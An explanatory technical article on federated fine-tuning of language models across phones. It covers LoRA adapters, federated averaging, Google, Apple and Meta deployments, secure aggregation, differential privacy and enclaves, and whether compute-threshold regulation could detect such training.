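# Federated fine-tuning of language models on phones and other consumer devices

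## What federated fine-tuning is, and the question it raises for compute rules

Federated fine-tuning adjusts a trained AI model using data that stays on users' own devices. A company sends a model, or a small add-on to one, to many phones. Each phone trains it on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting changes. A server averages these changes into one new version, which goes out to everybody. The method is a branch of federated learning, which *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dates to around 2016. Google, Apple and Meta all run federated learning in production. Google, for instance, uses it to improve word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

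Federated fine-tuning is meant to protect privacy, but it also moves the training computation to the phones that hold the data. Several governments have tied AI rules to the amount of computation used to train a model, on the assumption that large amounts require a big, easily noticed building full of specialised chips. A phone maker with hundreds of millions of handsets in use could draw on a great many chips without such a building.

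### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in large tables, or matrices. To set those numbers, the training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and scores the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next stretch of text.

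Pre-training does this from scratch on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained model with a smaller, more specific set of text, such as medical notes or customer chats. Inference runs text through the model's matrices to produce the next word and changes no weights, so it needs only the forward half of the process. Training also runs the backward half, which requires keeping the intermediate results in memory. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same text.

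That difference matters for phones, because their makers designed them for inference. A recent phone chip contains a neural processing unit (NPU), which does little except multiply matrices for AI models, usually with short, rounded numbers. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) reports that shorter number formats fit more operations into each square millimetre of silicon and use less energy per operation. One very small network in its examples makes no errors with four-bit numbers. Training tends to be less forgiving, since it adds up many tiny corrections that coarse rounding can wipe out. An inference-grade device is one whose chip and software were built for running models, not for training them.

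The usual unit for the amount of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a movable decimal point. FLOP measure total work and FLOP per second measure speed, but people often confuse the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example with the A100, an Nvidia data-center chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year to do that much work at full rated speed, which no real cluster sustains.

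Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. Heim and Koessler put it at usually around 1% of the pre-training computation and, excluding one small robotics model, at most about 14%. They also cite estimates that the techniques developers apply after pre-training, of which fine-tuning is only one, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. These numbers are from 2024, and developers have since relied more on the later stages of training, so 1% may well be too low for the newest models.

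### Federated learning and its neighbours

In a federated learning system, devices hold the data and do the training. They send updates, instead of the data, to an aggregation server, the operator's computer that starts the work and combines the results. Daly and colleagues quote a 2019 definition under which devices send only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation", so the server is supposed to merge them at once rather than keep them for study.

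In each round of training, some of the operator's devices download the current model, train it on their own data and return their updates, which the server combines into the model for the next round. The devices whose updates go into a round are its cohort. The operator's fleet is all the devices it could ask to take part, and a cohort is normally a small part of the fleet.

Large models already train on thousands of chips at once, but in a data center one owner controls all the machines, fast cables link them, and any chip can work on any piece of the data. According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), federated learning differs in that the data belongs to many parties and stays with them, and the connections are slow and unreliable. An operator therefore has to plan for devices that drop out partway through training.

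On-device personalization looks like federated fine-tuning from the owner's side. The phone trains on the owner's data, perhaps overnight, and its suggestions improve. But nothing leaves the phone. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) treats local fine-tuning as essential for systems with no connection to the cloud. The difference between the two methods matters a lot for compute rules, because ten million phones that each personalize a model produce ten million slightly different models, none of which has had more training than one phone can give it. The phones' computation goes into a single model only when a server combines their updates.

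Federated fine-tuning is also close to decentralised training, in which computers that belong to different owners train one model over the ordinary internet. Taken literally, that definition covers a fleet of phones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves the term for projects in which a community supplies the computers and no central entity coordinates them. It uses "distributed" for a single company that trains across several of its own data centers. A fleet of phones resembles the community project in that thousands of people own the hardware, and the company in that one operator decides what the hardware does. It differs from both in purpose. A volunteer with a graphics card contributes computing power, and the training text can come from anywhere, whereas a phone is in the cohort because of the data stored on it.

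### LoRA: the small part that travels

Sending a whole model back and forth every round would be impractical on a phone connection, because a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The standard solution is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft for fine-tuning in data centers (*LoRA*, 2021).

Take one weight matrix, W. The model multiplies it by a list of numbers x, so that the output is Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second term:

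output = Wx + sB(Ax)

A and B are thin matrices. If x has 2,048 entries and the rank is 8, A maps those 2,048 numbers to 8, and B maps the 8 back to 2,048. The constant s scales the added term. Hu and colleagues start B at all zeros, so the added term is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B, which together are called the adapter. The model whose weights stay fixed is called the base model.

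A and B each hold 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 numbers, so the adapter has 32,768. W has 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, which is 128 times as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general size of the adapter as r(n_in + n_out), compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix, where r is the rank and n_in and n_out are the lengths of the input and output. At a fixed rank, doubling both lengths doubles the size of the adapter but quadruples the size of the full matrix, so the saving increases as models get bigger.

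Hu and colleagues guessed that so few numbers could be enough because the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough for a low-rank matrix to express, even though the model itself is not. Their tests supported this for the tasks they tried. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, retraining all 125 million parameters of RoBERTa base gave an average score of 86.4, while LoRA gave 87.2 with about 0.3 million trained numbers. Those are old models and narrow tasks, however. The result is evidence that an adapter can steer abilities a model already has, but much weaker evidence that an adapter could give a model substantial new ones.

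LoRA nearly eliminates the problem of sending updates between devices, but it saves much less memory and little computation. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues cut the file that records a fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. Memory use during training fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and each chip's speed rose only from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Every training example still has to pass through the whole base model, and the gradient still has to come back through it.

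Every phone in a fleet already holds the same base model, so the phones and the server exchange only the adapter. *Thermo-FL* (2026) describes a round in which each selected phone starts from the current shared adapter, trains it on private data and returns the difference. The server then combines the differences and applies the result to the shared adapter. *RBLA+* (2026) follows the same pattern but lets phones choose different ranks to suit their resources. At two bytes per number, the rank-8 adapter for the matrix above takes up 64 kilobytes, less than a typical photo.

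### Why regulators count computation

Building a capable model takes data, algorithms and computing power, which people in the field call compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for compute governance from four properties. Outsiders can detect large-scale computation because it needs thousands of specialised chips drawing a lot of electricity in one place. Governments can deny people compute by withholding chips. Compute is easy to quantify. Finally, a handful of firms dominate key steps in the chip supply chain.

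Computation also gives some indication of a model's capability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The relationship is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, well before anyone can test the model. Regulators can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which extra duties apply, such as 10^25 FLOP in one provision of the EU's AI Act. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter for choosing models to inspect more closely, because computation is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

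Of the four properties, detectability depends most on concentration. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. If the same computation were spread over enough ordinary homes, its power use would be hard to distinguish from normal household demand. Sastry and colleagues deliberately leave phones out of their scheme. Their first recommended safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy, and they use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centers. This exclusion is sensible as long as small devices have only small effects, but it leaves a gap if someone can combine them.

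*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile", and warns that such runs could become harder to detect within a decade if training across scattered machines keeps scaling. Kryś and colleagues report that newer algorithms let separate copies of a model synchronise with up to 500 times less traffic, and that start-ups have trained models of around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents the loss of the data-center bottleneck as a benefit, because it would let smaller actors train capable models too.

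This evidence concerns graphics processors, though, mostly powerful ones. Kryś and colleagues note that the models trained over the internet scored below others of similar size, and they expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any technique that works. They also say that nobody has a precise estimate of how much computing power one could pool from consumer graphics chips, which are themselves more powerful than phones.

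*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the model modifications that pose the greatest safety risks need a negligible amount of computation. If so, someone with bad intentions can modify a freely downloadable model on one rented machine, without a fleet of devices. A fleet matters to compute rules only when the change takes more computation than an operator could get elsewhere without being noticed, or when the data worth training on exists only on the devices.

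### The question in parts

Could an operator use a fleet of inference-grade devices to change a model at scale, outside any data center that a regulator oversees? The answer depends on several factors that can be checked separately.

The total computation available is the number of phones multiplied by their training speed (well below the NPU's advertised speed) and by the hours they spend idle and charging. A rough threshold for whether this is enough to fine-tune a frontier model is 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A model small enough for a phone would need far less.

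The total computing power of many phones doesn't help if their model updates cancel out or arrive too late. Combining the updates is hard because phones hold different data, and some will be faulty or controlled by attackers. A fair test is whether an adapter trained across thousands of phones performs nearly as well as one trained on a single machine with the same examples.

A phone can train an adapter only for a base model that fits in its memory, and the models that regulators worry about most are much too large for any phone. *Beyond End-to-End* (2026) reports that adapting LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, takes about 25 gigabytes, while typical mobile devices have 4 to 12. It proposes training one adapter at a time to get under the limit. In 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical ceiling for federated learning on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters, and considered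 billions out of reach even with methods like LoRA. Phones and training methods have improved since then, but how much they have raised that ceiling would have to be tested.

Legislators wrote compute rules with large training runs and large clusters in mind, so it is unclear whether the rules apply to federated fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because people fine-tune the same model repeatedly and re-measuring each time would be impractical. Under such a rule, a fleet of devices could fine-tune a model indefinitely without adding to the count.

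A federated fleet has a central point of control, the aggregation server, because the updates become a model only when the server combines them. Kryś and colleagues describe a "no off-switch" problem for networks that lack such a point. For a federated fleet, it is still unclear whether anyone besides the operator can tell that the server is running, and who has the authority to order it off.

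## How a federated training round works on millions of phones

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, described what they believed was the first federated learning system in production use. Google built it for Android phones, about 10 million of which were active in it on a typical day. The systems that Apple and Meta described two years later have much the same parts, but the three companies made different choices about which parts wait for which.

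### From an idle phone to a finished round

A phone trains only when its owner is unlikely to notice. An app such as Gboard stores examples on the phone, for instance the text the owner typed and the suggestions the keyboard offered, and deletes them after a set time. It registers a training job with Android, which starts the job only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi. If the owner picks up the phone or unplugs it, the job stops and frees the memory. Google also required at least 2 gigabytes of memory and a recent version of Android.

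Eligible phones check in with the aggregation server. Tens of thousands may be available around the same time, but the server normally picks a few hundred at random as the cohort and gives the rest a time to try again. With a very large fleet, it spreads out these times so that the phones don't all connect at once and swamp it. With a small fleet, it instead steers phones towards the same few minutes so that enough are present to start a round. Phones take part anonymously, so the server can't check a user's account. It relies on Android's attestation service to confirm that a request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine app.

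The server then sends each selected phone the current model and a plan, a file that specifies which examples to use, how to group them and how many times to go through them. Google's system accepted a plan only if it came from peer-reviewed code, passed tests in simulation and ran on every version of the training software it was meant to support. The last condition regularly causes problems because some phones run software many months older than the engineers' own.

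The phone trains on its own examples, typically one pass through a few hundred sentences, and uploads the difference between the weights it ends with and the weights it received. The server adds each difference to a running total in memory and keeps no copy of it. If enough phones report before the time limit, the server updates the shared model. Otherwise it abandons the round and starts again from the previous version. A round took two to three minutes for Gboard's word prediction.

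A language model's update can be larger than the text used to compute it. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that uploading the raw sentences might sometimes use less data, but they accept the extra traffic in exchange for better privacy.

### Federated averaging

Google's system mainly combined updates by federated averaging, which computes

new weights = old weights + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

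Here K is the number of phones in the cohort, n₁ is the number of examples that phone 1 trained on, and Δ₁ is its update (its weights after local training minus its weights before). Updates from phones with more examples count for more.

Take a single weight that currently stands at 0.500, and a cohort of three phones:

| Phone | Sentences (n) | Weight after local training | Update (Δ) | n × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
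| A | 100 | 0.600 | +0.100 | +10 |
| B | 300 | 0.480 | −0.020 | −6 |
| C | 600 | 0.550 | +0.050 | +30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | +34 |

Each phone uploads the value in its last column and its number of sentences. The server adds up the values (34) and the sentences (1,000), divides the first total by the second, and raises the shared weight by the result, 0.034, to 0.534. A plain average of the three updates would have raised it by 0.043, because phone A would have counted as much as phone C despite having a sixth as much text. The server needs only the two totals, so an operator can add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides each phone's numbers and reveals only the sums.

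Suppose each phone took just one training step, using all its examples at once. Its update would be its average gradient times a fixed step size, with the sign reversed. The weighted average of those updates would equal the step a single computer would take with all 1,000 sentences in one place. But rounds take minutes, and each round would then achieve only one step, so phones take many steps between uploads. After its first step, each phone computes gradients for a slightly different model, so the averaged update no longer equals what a single computer would produce.

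Operators can also change how the server uses the average. Gboard's server treats it as a gradient and applies momentum, which carries about nine-tenths of the previous round's movement into the next. Google's engineers found that this shortened training.

### Phones that drop out and phones that finish late

Phones drop out of a round when people pick them up, unplug them or leave the house. Bonawitz and colleagues found that on average 6% to 10% of the phones in a round dropped out, and more by day than by night. The server compensates by selecting 30% more phones than it needs, which engineers call over-selection. To get 1,000 updates, it starts 1,300 phones. If 10% of them drop out, 1,170 finish, and the server uses the first 1,000 updates and discards the other 170.

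This wastes a good deal of work. In Google's logs for one group of phones, 75% of training sessions ended with an accepted update, and 2% ended early because of an interruption. In another 22%, the phone finished training but reported after the server had closed the round. The 75% is close to the 77% that the selection rule implies (1,000 out of 1,300). An estimate of a fleet's useful computation has to allow for the discarded work.

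Availability also varies by time of day. In a mostly American group of phones, four times as many took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, because phones tend to sit idle on a charger at night. Some people's phones hardly ever qualify. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. As a safeguard, Google tested each finished model on live users before releasing it. This would reveal a model that had become worse overall, but might miss one that had become worse for a small group.

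Adding phones to a cohort soon makes little difference. In *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (Ramaswamy, Mathews and colleagues, 2019), the top guess of Gboard's emoji suggestion model was right 23.9% of the time with 20 phones per round, 25.3% with 200 and 25.5% with 500. Bonawitz and colleagues likewise found that a few hundred phones were enough for most models, and wrote that the algorithms of the time could efficiently use only hundreds of phones in parallel, even when many more were available. A fleet of 100 million phones doesn't train a model 100,000 times faster than a fleet of 1,000, because most of the phones aren't used in any given round.

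### Why Meta combines updates as they arrive

Meta's engineers ran into the same limit and changed the protocol. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that training times across millions of phones varied by a factor of more than 100, because phones differ in speed and their owners differ in how much they type. When the server waited for every phone in a cohort of 1,000, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed. Doubling the number of phones training at once from 1,300 to 2,600 shortened training by only 17% and increased communication by 73%.

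Over-selection avoids waiting for the slowest phones by dropping them from the round. But Huba and colleagues found that these phones often had the most text to train on, so the method systematically excluded the heaviest users.

Papaya can run without rounds. A phone downloads the current model whenever the server has room for it, trains, and uploads its update when it's done, and another phone immediately takes its place. The server collects updates in a buffer and changes the shared model as soon as the buffer holds a set number, for example 100 while 1,300 phones are training. No phone waits for another. The drawback is that updates can be stale. If a phone starts from version 40 of the model and uploads its update when the server has reached version 43, the update was computed from a model three versions old. Papaya weights each update by the phone's number of examples and by a factor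 that depends on how many versions it has missed.

Huba and colleagues compared the approaches on nearly 100 million Android phones, using a small language model that predicts the next word. The table gives the results after a million uploads. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, so lower is better. A score of 57 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely words.

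| How the server combines updates | Perplexity, all users | Perplexity, users with the most data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for every phone in the round | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Over-selects and discards the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Combines updates as they arrive | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Over-selection made training seven times faster, but perplexity for the heaviest users rose by 53%. Combining updates as they arrived was just as fast and gave the best model for everyone. With many phones training in parallel, it reached a fixed quality in about a fifth of the time and with about an eighth of the uploads. Roughly half of the speed-up came from updating the shared model more often, and the rest from no longer excluding slow phones. Meta's engineers were testing their own design, but they ran the methods side by side on the same phones and repeated each experiment three times,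 which is better evidence than most of this literature offers. Even so, no more than about 2,600 of the nearly 100 million phones trained at once.

Google had chosen fixed rounds because the cryptographic form of secure aggregation needs a group of phones that stays together for the whole round. Meta replaced the cryptographic form with one that relies on an enclave, a protected part of a server chip. By 2024 Google's own engineers, Daly and colleagues, were reporting that phones that have to wait are more likely to drop out, and that a small change elsewhere in the system can push a round past a cut-off and make it fail. Rounds also fail in normal operation, so engineers struggle to tell a real fault from an ordinary time-out.

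FTTE, a 2026 system from MIT, is a more recent attempt to cope with uneven devices, but its main results come from simulation.

### What Google has trained on phones

Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-documented case. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes an early use, improving the searches that the keyboard suggests while someone types. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) gives the figures for a later use, next-word prediction. The model had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and took up 1.4 megabytes on the phone. The server needed 100 to 500 updates to close a round. Training took 3,000 rounds over four to five days, in which 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences. Bonawitz and colleagues report that this was about seven times slower than training the same model in a data center.

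Google compared this model with an identical one trained on a server and with the older system, which relied on counts of word sequences. On text stored on users' phones, the top suggestion was right 15.8% of the time for the federated model, 15.0% for the server-trained one and 12.5% for the older system. In live use, people clicked on suggestions from either neural model about 10% more often than on those from the older system.

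That result appears to show that training across many phones can match training on one machine, but the two models trained on different examples. The server had short snippets that some users had agreed to share while typing in Google's apps, and the phones held untruncated text from other apps as well. On the server's snippets, the two models scored almost the same, at 16.4% and 16.5%. The federated model's small lead may well have come from its better data.

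Google's emoji model, trained for about 2,000 rounds with 1,000 phones in each, had similar results. In a live test, compared with a keyboard that didn't predict emoji, people shared 5.5% more emoji with the federated model and 3.6% more with a server-trained one. The federated model was worse than the server-trained one at judging when to offer an emoji, but Ramaswamy and colleagues could measure this only on the server's snippets, which they considered less representative of what people type.

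By 2023 the models had grown only a little. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty, with 2.4 million to 6.4 million parameters depending on the vocabulary. The cohorts had grown much more, to 6,500 phones, mainly for privacy rather than speed. Google now added random noise to the combined update for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the model, and a large cohort helps the useful signal stand out from the noise.

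Those cohorts start to strain the supply of phones, even in a very large fleet, because only some phones hold the data a given model needs. Google trains a separate model for each language and country, and Xu and colleagues estimated that these groups ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. In Portugal, which had about 830,000, cohorts of 6,500 would use every phone once in 128 rounds. Training there took 530 rounds, so some phones trained as many as eight times. Repeats weaken the privacy guarantee, so Google limited them with a timer that kept a phone out of training for two to six days after it had taken part.

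Across all languages, training took 430 to 3,600 rounds. In German, British English, French, Italian and European Portuguese, people picked the suggested word 3% to 8% more often than with the old system of word counts. In American English, where Google already had a neural model without differential privacy, the new model roughly matched it. Smart Compose, which suggests longer phrases, uses the same models without further training. In Spanish, it offered suggestions 9.5% more often with the new model than with the previous one.

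Google pre-trained these models on public web pages before federated training, which saved about 1,000 rounds in one test. The method is therefore close to federated fine-tuning, except that the phones retrain every weight of a very small model instead of training an adapter for a large one.

By October 2024, according to Daly and colleagues, Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy. They also list an Android model that guesses which words someone wants to select, reply suggestions in Google Messages, and a model that recognises the spoken phrase that wakes a voice assistant. All of these are narrow tools that rank, complete or detect something, rather than general-purpose chatbots.

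### Apple's federated tuning and Meta's analytics

Apple started from a different problem, which was how to adjust the settings of software that personalizes itself on each phone without collecting the data the software uses (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*). In federated evaluation, a phone runs the existing system on stored examples and reports how well it did. In federated tuning, the phone repeats this with many different settings, and the server works out which to try next.

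In one news recommendation system, an algorithm on each phone ranks articles by the owner's interests. It has a few adjustable settings, such as how quickly an old interest fades. Each phone tries random combinations of settings and scores each one by how well its predictions match the articles the owner opened or skipped. Thousands of phones return millions of scores, the server narrows the settings to the most promising cluster, and the process repeats. One run tuned 6 settings in 6 cycles, and another tuned 11 in 42. In live tests, each raised the number of articles people read per day by just under 2%.

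Apple's speech recognition had about 30 settings that governed how the phone used sources such as the owner's contacts to recognise unusual words. Nobody had transcribed the recordings on the phones, so Paulik and colleagues tuned the settings using an error estimate based on the recogniser's confidence in each word. They tested the result on 1,504 requests that contained a user's personal vocabulary and in which the on-device recogniser had changed the transcript. Adding the tuned on-device recogniser reduced the share of wrong words in these requests from 24.4% to 20.1%. Such requests were a small fraction of all traffic.

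Federated tuning barely counts as on-device training, because the phone only runs the system forwards and scores the output, while the server does the learning. This works well on a device equipped only for inference, but it can't change a large model much, because random search works for a few dozen settings and not for millions of weights. Apple later extended the system to federated learning for its keyboard and spoken trigger phrases.

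Apple's phones also join in differently from Google's. Each phone downloads a list of available tasks and picks one at random, using probabilities that Apple sets. The server closes a task once it has enough results. Only phones whose owners have opted in to data collection take part, and owners can check the privacy settings to see what their phone has sent.

Meta extended its Papaya design from training to statistics. The system in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) lets analysts write ordinary database queries that run on people's devices and return only combined results. Meta optimised it for one or very few rounds of collection, and it does not train a model. Analytics and training systems look alike from outside, so a count of "federated" systems on consumer devices should separate them.

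### The limit of 10 to 20 million parameters

After Google had been running federated learning for most of a decade, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit on model size at 10 to 20 million parameters. The largest Gboard models of 2023 were below that limit, at 6.4 million parameters, while LLaMA2-7B is 350 to 700 times larger than the limit.

In earlier years engineers worried mostly about the connection. By 2024, according to Daly and colleagues, the phone's memory and computing power had become the main bottleneck for large models. LoRA saves least on those two. A limit of 10 million trained parameters would allow rank-8 adapters for about 300 matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, or a base model of some 1.3 billion parameters, but each phone would still have to hold and run the whole base model.

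The figure is one company's judgement in October 2024 about what works reliably across a mixed fleet, not a physical limit. An operator that accepted only the newest phones, with several times the memory of the 2-gigabyte handsets Google once admitted, could presumably train something larger, but its fleet would be smaller and its users less representative.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) suggested that enclaves might play a larger role in features built on generative AI. A year later, Daly and colleagues at Google went further and proposed that phones upload encrypted data to enclaves, where the training would take place, instead of counting on better phones to solve the problem.

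## Privacy protections, and the move of training back to the server

A phone's update can reveal what its owner typed, even though it contains no sentences. Training makes the model more likely to suggest words from the owner's text, so someone who compares the weights before and after training can often work out which words those were. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model this way and recovered the typed words with high accuracy, as well as their order. Two common countermeasures, training on small batches and adding noise on the phone, didn't stop the attack.

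The attack requires access to an individual phone's update. Google's basic defence is a set of internal rules, which protect users as long as Google follows them. According to Zhang and colleagues, a team separate from Gboard's engineers runs the training service, which keeps no log of individual updates. Google has also added two mathematical protections. Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server, and differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the finished model.

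### Secure aggregation

In the earlier example of federated averaging, three phones held the values +10, −6 and +30, and the server needed only their sum, 34. To hide the separate values, each pair of phones agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask, that the server can't see. One phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours, so every result is between 0 and 99.

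Suppose A and B agree on 52, A and C on 17, and B and C on 81:

| Phone | True value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +52 + 17 | 79 |
| B | −6 | −52 + 81 | 23 |
| C | +30 | −17 − 81 | 32 (−68 + 100) |
| Sum | 34 | 0 | 134, which wraps around to 34 |

Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. The 79 from phone A alone doesn't reveal the phone's true value, because with other masks any true value could have produced it. A real phone rounds every number in its update to a whole number and then masks it, and the wrap-around point is high enough that the true sum doesn't reach it.

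If phone C drops out after agreeing on its masks, they stay in A's and B's numbers and make the total useless. The phones therefore split the secrets behind their masks into pieces beforehand and share the pieces with one another, so that enough of the remaining phones can reconstruct the missing secrets. This takes several exchanges of messages, and phones have to stay online throughout. Gascón and Raykova (2026) blame this requirement for the protocol's limited use in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Xu and colleagues found training with secure aggregation notably slower, and only two of their more than twenty Gboard models used it.

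Newer protocols need only one message from each phone. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Willow, which does this by having an extra committee check the server's addition.

The standard protocol also assumes that the server is "honest but curious": it follows the steps but studies whatever it receives. A dishonest operator could fill a cohort with fake phones and a single real one, then subtract the fake phones' values from the total to recover the real update. In 2024 Daly and colleagues called a scalable defence against this an open problem.

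### Differential privacy: clipping and noise

Even when each person's update is hidden, the sum of the updates can reveal information about one person. If someone types the same phone number every day, a model trained on the sum might later suggest it to a stranger. Differential privacy limits this risk by ensuring that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model without that person's data.

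Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of models that training might produce,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any training result. With ε = 1.1, no result is more than about three times as likely with that data as without it. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit. For Gboard, one person's data means all the data that training uses from one phone, not just a single sentence.

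Training meets this condition in two steps, clipping and adding noise. Clipping limits the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Xu and colleagues set the limit at 5 for one British English model. A phone whose update has length 12 multiplies every entry by 5/12, and a phone whose update has length 4 leaves it unchanged. No single update can then change the cohort's sum by more than 5. The server then adds a random number to each entry of the sum, with a standard deviation of 35, which is the clipping limit times a noise multiplier of 7.

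The server then divides the sum by the number of phones, so a larger cohort dilutes the noise. In Google's tests, 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 trained a model about as good as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. After the division, the noise is the same in both cases, but the larger cohort's sum has 13 times as much noise to mask each person's contribution.

### Why phones need DP-FTRL

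Standard differentially private training gets much of its protection from random selection. If the server picks each cohort uniformly at random from a large population, an attacker can't tell whether a given person took part in a given round, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. But phones decide for themselves when to check in. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server has to take all of them, so the selection isn't random.

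DP-FTRL, the algorithm Google adopted instead, does not need random selection. A model's weights depend on the running total of all updates so far, so errors in single rounds matter little if the total is accurate. The server can therefore add noise in one round and subtract the same noise later. If it adds noise of 3 in the first round, then subtracts that 3 and adds new noise of 1 in the second, the running total is off by only 1.

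Adding fresh noise to every running total would not be enough, though, because a person who took part in round 1 is in every later total, and someone could average the noise away. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and builds each running total from these noisy sums. With 2,000 rounds, each round is in only about a dozen blocks, and a dozen blocks are enough to build any total, so noise and exposure both grow slowly as training goes on.

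The algorithm still has to limit how often each phone takes part and set a minimum number of rounds between its turns. This is easy to do because each phone can store a record of the models it has helped train and skip rounds accordingly. Google first used DP-FTRL in production for Spanish next-word prediction, with 6,500 phones a round for 2,000 rounds over six days.

### What the guarantees are worth, and what they cost

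For the more than thirty private Gboard models that Google had launched by October 2024, Daly and colleagues report ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10^−10. Suppose an attacker thinks it is 50% likely that a certain phone took part in training. Leaving δ aside, seeing the finished model can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 0.994. When ε is 13.69, the limit is 99.9999%, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing.

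Actual leakage is probably much smaller, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data. McMahan and Thakurta defend even weak guarantees because they force an operator to limit each person's influence. Google also states its guarantees in a related measure called ρ, for which smaller is again better. The models launched by 2024 had a ρ of at most 1.86, while the 2020 US Census used 2.63. The 1.86 figure matches the ρ of the next-word model for Portugal, which had the smallest population.

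Noise seems to have done little harm to Gboard's accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared the private models with neural models trained without noise. In American English, people picked suggested words 0.39% less often with the private model, but the suggestions matched what people ended up typing 0.11% more often. In Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private models were slightly ahead on both measures. But Google had also begun pre-training its models on public web text, which may have offset some of the harm, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the noise.

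Privacy protection more clearly increases the number of phones and days that training needs. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the operator adds the noise. Users and outside experts had no way to check what Google's server did. Phones can each add a little noise instead, so that only the sum is well protected, but this has generally reduced accuracy more than adding noise on the server.

### Training inside an enclave

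In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed confidential federated computation to address both this problem and the limit of 10 to 20 million parameters. A phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them. An enclave on the server decrypts them, computes the gradients, adds the noise and releases only the finished model.

An enclave keeps its memory secret from everyone else on the machine, including the machine's administrators. In a process called attestation, the chip can also compute and sign a fingerprint of the exact software running inside, which lets a remote phone check that software.

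In Google's system, the phone first contacts a key service that runs in enclaves. The phone checks the service's signed fingerprint against a public log that nobody can edit undetected. It then encrypts its data with the service's public key and attaches an access policy, a list of the programs that may read the data. Google publishes the policies and programs in the same log. When a program on the server requests the decryption key, the service releases it only if the program's fingerprint is on the list.

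*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), an early account of the design, describes an example policy that lets one program select data and a second sum it, with noise added to keep ε at 1 or less. Each program may read the data only once. The key service stores the record of past reads with the key, so an operator who erased the record to read the data again would also destroy the key.

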